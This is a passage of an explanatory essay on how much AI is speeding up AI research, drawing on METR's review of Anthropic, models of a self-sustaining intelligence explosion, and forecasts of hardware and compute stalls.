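The index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a known correct answer, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a one-year average would understate.

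### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast as before, which is Ord's figure, the same 80% share would mean that AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3.

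Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Rodriguez reports that METR considered other explanations, such as a wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, because progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

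In interviews, researchers described how Claude had changed their work. One said colleagues had found very promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Most of the gain comes from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that research without human help would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision.

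Employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

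METR had studied such questions before. In an account of its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) says the most severe problem is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the survey.

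Measures of code have a similar weakness. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That increase doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, because nobody knows how much of the code Anthropic would have considered worth writing by hand.

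A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be real. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the writing 12 times faster, the project takes about 5.4 weeks, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Almost all the remaining time goes to experiments, which need chips. Speeding up coding further would then help little unless AI systems also chose better experiments or reduced the computing each one needs.

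### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing in the coming weeks.

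Anthropic already had a reason to measure this, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. By then, it plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, so the statement was accurate by a very small margin. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

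On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card assesses one model while the filing concerns the company's future research. The filing is partly a forecast, so it adds little independent support to METR's measurement.

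Several researchers changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and later said he had been seriously wrong. He was responding to METR's report, so his reaction shows that its estimate surprised a well-informed observer but does not independently confirm it.

### A doubling is not yet a self-sustaining loop

If AI tools made a company's research twice as fast and then stopped improving, progress would continue at the higher speed but would not accelerate. A self-sustaining loop has to keep making research faster, and to continue through a hardware stall, it has to do so on fixed hardware.

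METR could not observe that case, because Anthropic was acquiring more chips throughout. Under the equation for idea production, progress can speed up while hardware grows even if it would slow down on fixed hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research, adding researchers causes no duplicated work (λ = 1) and r, the returns to research effort, is 0.8. Suppose also that in one year the compute available for AI researchers grows 2.6-fold, the growth that Epoch AI reported for the compute behind AI agents, and software becomes 5 times as efficient. Research effort is then 13 times as large and each further percentage gain is 7.5 times harder, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7, not far below what METR found.

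Without the extra chips, research effort would have grown only 5-fold by the time software became 5 times as efficient. Each further gain would still be 7.5 times harder, so progress would be a third slower than at the start. An outside observer who measured only the case with extra chips could easily and wrongly conclude that the feedback loop needs no additional hardware.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more data. Its analysis of the limits is redacted. The finding also concerns a company that expects to keep growing. Mint reports that Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. We can therefore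 infer little from the finding about progress in a year when no new chips arrive.

### Full automation and the strength of the feedback

Several recent analyses, all published before METR's findings, address whether the loop could sustain itself. In the earliest, the 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged r on fixed hardware to be between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for either outcome. Their analysis starts from AI systems that already do all AI research.

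This result assumes that a company can make up for weaker researchers by running more of them. Tadepalli objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published nine days before METR's report. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same doubt applies to large numbers of AI systems that can't yet do the hardest parts of research.

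Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate depends on how strong the feedback already was, which outsiders could hardly measure in September because the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. METR's findings suggest that the feedback is stronger than public data indicated, but they don't establish that it is five times stronger.

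Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues published a framework that separates two ways AI can help research, by doing more kinds of tasks and by doing the same tasks with less compute. Tadepalli says they focus on measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, rather than deriving the response from a model of individual research tasks. This requires fewer assumptions than his own approach but makes less use of historical data. A forecast based on such measurements depends on the responses not changing as AI systems take over tasks that only people can do today.

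In another 2026 model, by Cunningham and Shetty, research is like picking apples, and AI can reach every apple up to a certain height. The model assumes that AI labour is abundant, so only the height AI can reach limits progress. Abundant labour would be a poor assumption if hardware stalled, because the stock of chips limits how many AI systems can do research at once.

### Two conditions instead of one

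Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of research effort with a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and AI systems can do some. AI's capability is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency is the work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Tadepalli sets σ (sigma), which measures how easily tasks replace each other, at 0.61. A value below 1 means that the tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of another.

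If L is the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do, total research cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

however much compute is available. The tasks that only people can do hold everything else back. But capability alone is not enough either. When compute is limited, automating more tasks eventually just spreads the same AI labour over more of them.

The table applies his formulas to an invented laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run AI systems equal to another 3,000. Research output is in units of one human researcher's work.

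| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with compute for 3,000 AI researchers | Output with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 3,150 | 5,900 |
| 75% | 4,000 | 35,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 370,000 |

Beyond 75%, gains in capability add nothing unless the laboratory gets more chips or its AI systems become more efficient. During a hardware stall, only greater efficiency could raise the limit of 4,000.

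A self-sustaining loop therefore has to meet two conditions. Suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). With λ for the effect of duplicated work and β for the growing difficulty of new ideas, as before, the two returns are

r<sub>E</sub> = λη/β for efficiency

r<sub>C</sub> = λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability

With fixed hardware and a fixed human staff, progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1. The smaller return determines the speed in the long run. Tadepalli's model, unlike Eth and Davidson's, does not require AI to take over all research. In his model AI never quite does, but the human share of research can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate anyway.

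To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months. He combines it with data on how long different tasks take people and assumes that the lengths of the longest tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the time horizon brings the same fraction of the remaining tasks within reach, for example 30%. The estimated return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends heavily on the Pareto assumption. If some parts of research are difficult for reasons other than their length, such as judging which problem is worth working on, people may still have to do them even as time horizons lengthen.

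The efficiency return comes from published estimates of how fast the compute needed for fixed tasks has fallen, divided by the growth of research inputs. It is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli sampled all the inputs at random from their ranges and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them.

A central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the speed of progress by only about 5%, while with a return of 0.9 it would lower the speed by about 7%. So for a long time, people would find it hard to tell the beginning of an intelligence explosion from a gradual slowdown.

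The estimate would also fall below 1 if growing compute produced even a small part of the past efficiency gains. In Davidson's invented example of scale-dependence, growing compute accounts for about a quarter of a year's gains, and removing a quarter from Tadepalli's figure leaves a return of 0.8. Faster efficiency progress would raise the estimate. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

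The 49% figure also leaves out two ways a chip shortage could slow research. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments or for training new models. A hardware stall would limit all three. Including experiments and training would make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, by an amount that depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiments.

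METR's findings are not a clear reason to raise the 49% estimate, because the public ones concern test scores, which are closer to capability, while efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Faster progress also need not mean a higher return. If software gains grew twice as fast because research effort did too, the ratio between them would not change. To update the estimate, researchers would need to know how fast Anthropic's efficiency had improved on fixed tasks and how much human and AI research effort had gone into it. METR saw historical data on how efficiently models were trained and run, along with staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but the public version does not contain the figures needed for that calculation.

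## Forecasts of a hardware stall and what they imply for AI

A forecast of a hardware stall can mean at least three things. Transistors may stop shrinking, a dollar may stop buying more computation each year, or AI companies may become unable to keep adding chips because money, electricity or memory runs short. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, transistor shrinking has already slowed a great deal, while training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year.

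### Transistors that stop shrinking

In 2023, an essay in the magazine Asterisk gave two physical reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. The first is that a smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and once that energy is as low as that of random thermal motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself. The essay cites an estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long. The second is that manufacturers print circuits with light, which can't form features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning body, expected this method to reach its limit around 2029.

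Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of their progress. Assuming that transistors can't become smaller than roughly a single silicon atom, it predicts that GPU progress will stop between 2027 and 2035.

In late 2021, the blogger Veedrac argued against an early hardware stall. Veedrac wrote that device scaling was still surprisingly strong, and that the commonly cited physical limits left more room for progress than people suggested. If transistors stopped shrinking, manufacturers could still stack them in layers, find cheaper ways to make chips, or build far larger systems.

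Veedrac's own review, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, reports mixed results. The 3-nanometre generation made the densest chips only about 35% denser. Much of the shortfall came from SRAM, the fast memory made from transistors on the processor. In one version of the 3-nanometre process, an SRAM cell was the same size as in the 5-nanometre generation. The manufacturers TSMC and Intel promise an improvement of just under 20% for the next generation. Veedrac concludes that the evidence favours those who think Moore's law is in trouble.

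The industry's roadmap has also pushed back the date when the spacing of wires will reach a certain minimum, from 2028 to 2033. According to the roadmap, this is partly because other improvements, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip, save space without narrower wires. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay shows that shrinking has plateaued or that engineers keep finding easier gains.

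The claim that large budgets could buy much more compute held up best. AI processors also improved so fast that Veedrac could no longer tell how much smaller transistors had contributed. Part of the gain came from designers filling the processors with circuits for matrix multiplication.

John Hennessy of Stanford University takes a similar view of the chips themselves, noting in the slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that the time between chip generations is increasing and that demand for compute grows about twice as fast as GPUs improve. The people who predicted that transistors would shrink more slowly were therefore largely right. Their forecasts are less informative about AI, because developers have found other ways to get more computation.

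### A dollar that stops buying more

According to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation of 2011 and has since risen. But the performance of AI hardware per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so designers must be getting more useful work out of each transistor.

Some of chip designers' methods for speeding up GPUs will run out, including calculating with shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing older chips that use 16-bit numbers with newer ones that use as few as 4 bits. This makes progress look almost twice as fast. From 4 bits, designers could halve the length only twice more. Epoch AI's figure of 49% already corrects for the length of numbers, so price-performance by that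 measure could keep growing after numbers can't be shortened further.

Special-purpose circuits also have a limit, since a designer can dedicate a circuit to a single task only once. Asterisk's essay estimated that they might increase speed by up to 10 times and that stacking could make chips at least 10 times denser by 2030. Both would postpone a stall in price-performance but not rule it out.

The essay's most pessimistic scenario concerned memory. A processor has to wait while data travel to and from memory, and over 20 years the speed of this connection had risen only 30-fold, compared with 90,000-fold for peak processor speed. A six-month training run could spend about two and a half months moving data. If developers allowed that time to double at most, and memory kept improving at its old rate, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The essay suggested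 that GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040.

The largest training runs are better evidence against the scenario than GPT-5, which arrived in 2025 but probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 25 times GPT-4's training compute, based on the comparison with GPT-4 in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Training compute therefore passed the supposed limit for 2030 within about two years.

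The essay had listed ways around the problem, including stacking memory chips in layers for faster access and FlashAttention, which reduces how often a Transformer reads its memory. Veedrac's review finds that the industry has mostly used larger stacks. The density of ordinary memory chips still doubles only about once a decade.

### Money, power and parts that run short

Another kind of forecast is that companies won't be able to add chips as quickly, even if chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once, because nobody knows what the investment would earn. They prefer to fund one expansion, see what customers pay for the resulting AI, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger expansions require slower kinds of construction.

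| Step needed | Compute investment by one company | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

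Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. Epoch AI expected training compute to escape the slowdown for another year or two, since companies could give training a larger share of their chips. It also mentioned a counterexample, xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build instead of the usual one to two years.

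So far, spending has not slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But one year is a short test, because the longest delays in the forecast come at investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

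Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, but says runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of the reported 4.8-fold.

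Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) adds that part of the past growth was easy because factories could switch existing production to AI chips. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Once AI takes most of the existing capacity, companies need new factories to make more AI chips.

By 2026, several supplies were short:

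- Chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*
- Memory. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, as Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, reports.
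- Power and construction workers. Alderson, a blogger, suspects that shortages of both are delaying many data centres, and expects little relief before new chip factories open in 2028.
- Money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital expenditure of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, loans or new investors.

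Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Users have noticed the shortage of computing capacity. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic accidentally made its programming agent, Claude Code, less capable at least three times while trying to free up capacity.

The supply limits of 2026 are reasons to expect slower growth later in the decade, but they do not show that growth will stop. Prices rise when demand outruns supply, even if supply is growing quickly, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips was still growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier study of limits, from 2024, estimated that chip production in 2030 would allow a training run of between 10<sup>29</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it would reach about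 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the start of 2030, which is within that range.

### How Cotra's forecast went wrong

Forecasts of AI usually multiply a hardware trend by a software trend. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes it, she starts with the amount of computation a human brain performs and uses it to estimate how much compute it would take to train an equally powerful network with current methods.

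The model then lowers that requirement every year as algorithms improve, and raises the amount of compute that developers can afford as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable compute meets the requirement. Cotra averaged over several biological comparisons, including one to all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she also left a 10% chance that all of them were far too low. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

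Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices quite well but erred on software, the part on which she said she had spent the least time. She began with Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition and one of about 13 months for mixed-integer solvers. She then chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but not on a transformative AI that nobody has built yet. Her final assumption was progress of about 1.3-fold a year, or a halving every 32 months.

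A 2025 review by John Crox compared this with Epoch AI's estimate of 3-fold a year. It also found that compute had grown faster than predicted, partly because Cotra had ignored longer training runs. Effective compute had therefore grown 10.7-fold a year rather than the predicted 3.6-fold.

To see which error mattered more, suppose for simplicity that transformative AI needs 10<sup>12</sup> times the effective compute of 2020 and that all rates stay constant.

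| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only compute growth corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only software progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the software rate alone removes nine of the ten years. The full models give different dates because they include more than these two rates, but their dates move in the same direction. Davidson's 2023 version, which adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, originally gave a median of 2043 and gives 2030 with Epoch AI's measurements.

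One of Cotra's critics, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that her whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten replies that developers seem on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law ends, so the assumption mattered little. That reply is reasonable if hardware keeps growing, but it does not address a stall. If compute had frozen in 2020, the same total progress would have taken 105 years with software improving 1.3-fold a year, or 25 years at 3-fold a year. Both figures depend on software improving just as fast on frozen hardware.

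### A forecast that ties software to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency.
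2. When effective compute grows by 1%, the time horizon grows by a constant γ%. The estimate of γ (gamma) is about 0.45.
3. Software follows the usual equation for producing ideas, but the only research effort that counts is compute for experiments. In the long run, software efficiency then grows r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is again the returns to research effort.
4. Companies increase training compute and experimental compute at the same rate, g.

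Together these give

growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and if compute stops growing, the time horizon eventually stops growing too. In the third step, extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, contribute nothing, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

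Whitfill and colleagues tested the second step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. Once each family and test had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of text. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive because it comes from only two families.

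The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the 2018 to 2025 rate, so the slowdown comes from spending rather than a stall in chip technology.

AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if each doubling takes seven months before the slowdown and 14 afterwards, a milestone two doublings past the start of the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings past it arrives 42 months late. If the largest models gain less from compute, as the fit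 weakly suggested, the delays grow, and a time horizon of one week would arrive seven years late instead of two.

With human researchers added to the model, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They use estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. They did not calculate the effect of a complete freeze in compute, but their formula implies that software would still improve about 1.35-fold a year, doubling in efficiency every 28 months, as long as the staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

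*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper on time horizons, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow progress "somewhat" and companies partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

The proportional rule has the same weakness as Sahal's derivation for factories. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the data fit the rule but would also fit if software had improved for other reasons. METR's later finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute is evidence against strict proportionality. The rule could still hold if compute for experiments did grow faster, or it may have stopped applying once AI systems began to contribute to research, an exception that Whitfill and colleagues allow for.

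### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The third step of that model assumes that new ideas depend entirely on experiments. But more or better researchers could choose more promising ideas, design experiments more carefully and learn more from small models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but concludes that it is unconvincing.

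Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when relative prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company then uses 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

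If the elasticity is above 1, research labour and compute are substitutes, so large amounts of labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits total research effort however many researchers are added. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is then implausible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause one.

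The first version of their model uses researchers and raw compute as inputs. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version measures compute by the number of experiments it allows at close to the scale of the best current models, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

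The same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose that in one year wages and staff stay the same, compute becomes 1.5 times cheaper, the best models take 5 times as much compute to train, and a company responds by buying 5 times as much compute for research. In the first version, use rises much more than the price falls, which implies an elasticity of about 4. In the second, a full-scale experiment takes 5 times as much compute and so costs 3.3 times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments with the same staff, so the elasticity is zero.

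The data are too weak to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and several variables involve guesswork. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, so any changes companies made to that number don't appear in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

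The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also in dispute. In one calculation for his paper with Snodin and Becker, Whitfill assumed that training took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. Experiments would then use nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. The difference would not affect the elasticities if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has.

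The complementarity in the second version would not by itself make software progress slower during a hardware stall than before it. If all compute stopped growing, the best models would stop growing too, so the number of experiments a company could run at their scale would stay the same. In Whitfill and Wu's data, that number was also constant while software improved quickly. Complementarity would still prevent large numbers of AI researchers from speeding up progress on fixed hardware.

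### Scenarios for frozen compute

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months. The table starts from these rates and compares what these disagreements imply if compute stops growing. Its rows are scenarios, not forecasts, and differ in how much of the software progress would survive. That share is measured in doublings, so if three tenths survives, software efficiency goes from doubling 1.58 times a year to 0.48 times.

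| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 15× | 3.1 months | about 50,000× |
| Compute freezes, all software progress survives | 3× | 7.6 months | 81× |
| Compute freezes, three tenths survive | 1.4× | 25 months | 3.7× |
| Compute freezes, none survives | none | never | none |

Epoch AI's best guess is that software currently improves 10-fold a year. If that is right, the doubling time after a hardware freeze would be 3.6 months if the full growth rate survived and 12 months if three tenths of it did.

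A complete freeze is more drastic than most of the forecasts above. If chips stopped improving but training budgets kept growing, compute could still rise 3.5-fold a year, and effective compute would double every 3.5 months. If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving at their recent rate, effective compute would double every 5.6 months. Both figures assume that software progress stays at 3-fold a year. The end of transistor shrinking therefore matters less to AI in the short run than a halt in spending growth.

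It is most plausible that software progress would fully survive a hardware stall if researchers can substitute for compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's first version, and if new methods work almost as well at the old scale as at a larger one. Davidson supports the second condition by arguing that scale-dependence has little effect within a single year. Mathematical solvers are a partial precedent, since they kept improving after new processors had mostly stopped making them faster. But research effort would also have to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find. If AI systems supplied much more of that effort, software could improve faster than 3-fold a year.

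The version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that includes human researchers comes close to the three-tenths scenario. Its doubling time of 28 months after a freeze depends on research staff growing 1.6-fold a year, which a company might not be able to afford if its products improved more slowly. Progress after a freeze would be slower still if more of it depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that 88% of the explained efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. If the same were true of current progress, software efficiency would double about every five years after a freeze.

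The scenario with no surviving progress has the weakest support. It matches the main model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker only in the long run, because with constant experimental compute their equation still produces new ideas, but ever more slowly. With their r of 0.95 and no duplicated work, the first doubling after a freeze would take about 11 months, the second 23 and the third 48. Software would become about five times as efficient in four years, more than in the three-tenths scenario, although growth would be slower by the end. Progress would stop at once only if every improvement came from larger training runs, and even the estimates that attribute the most progress to scale include some gains that work at any size.
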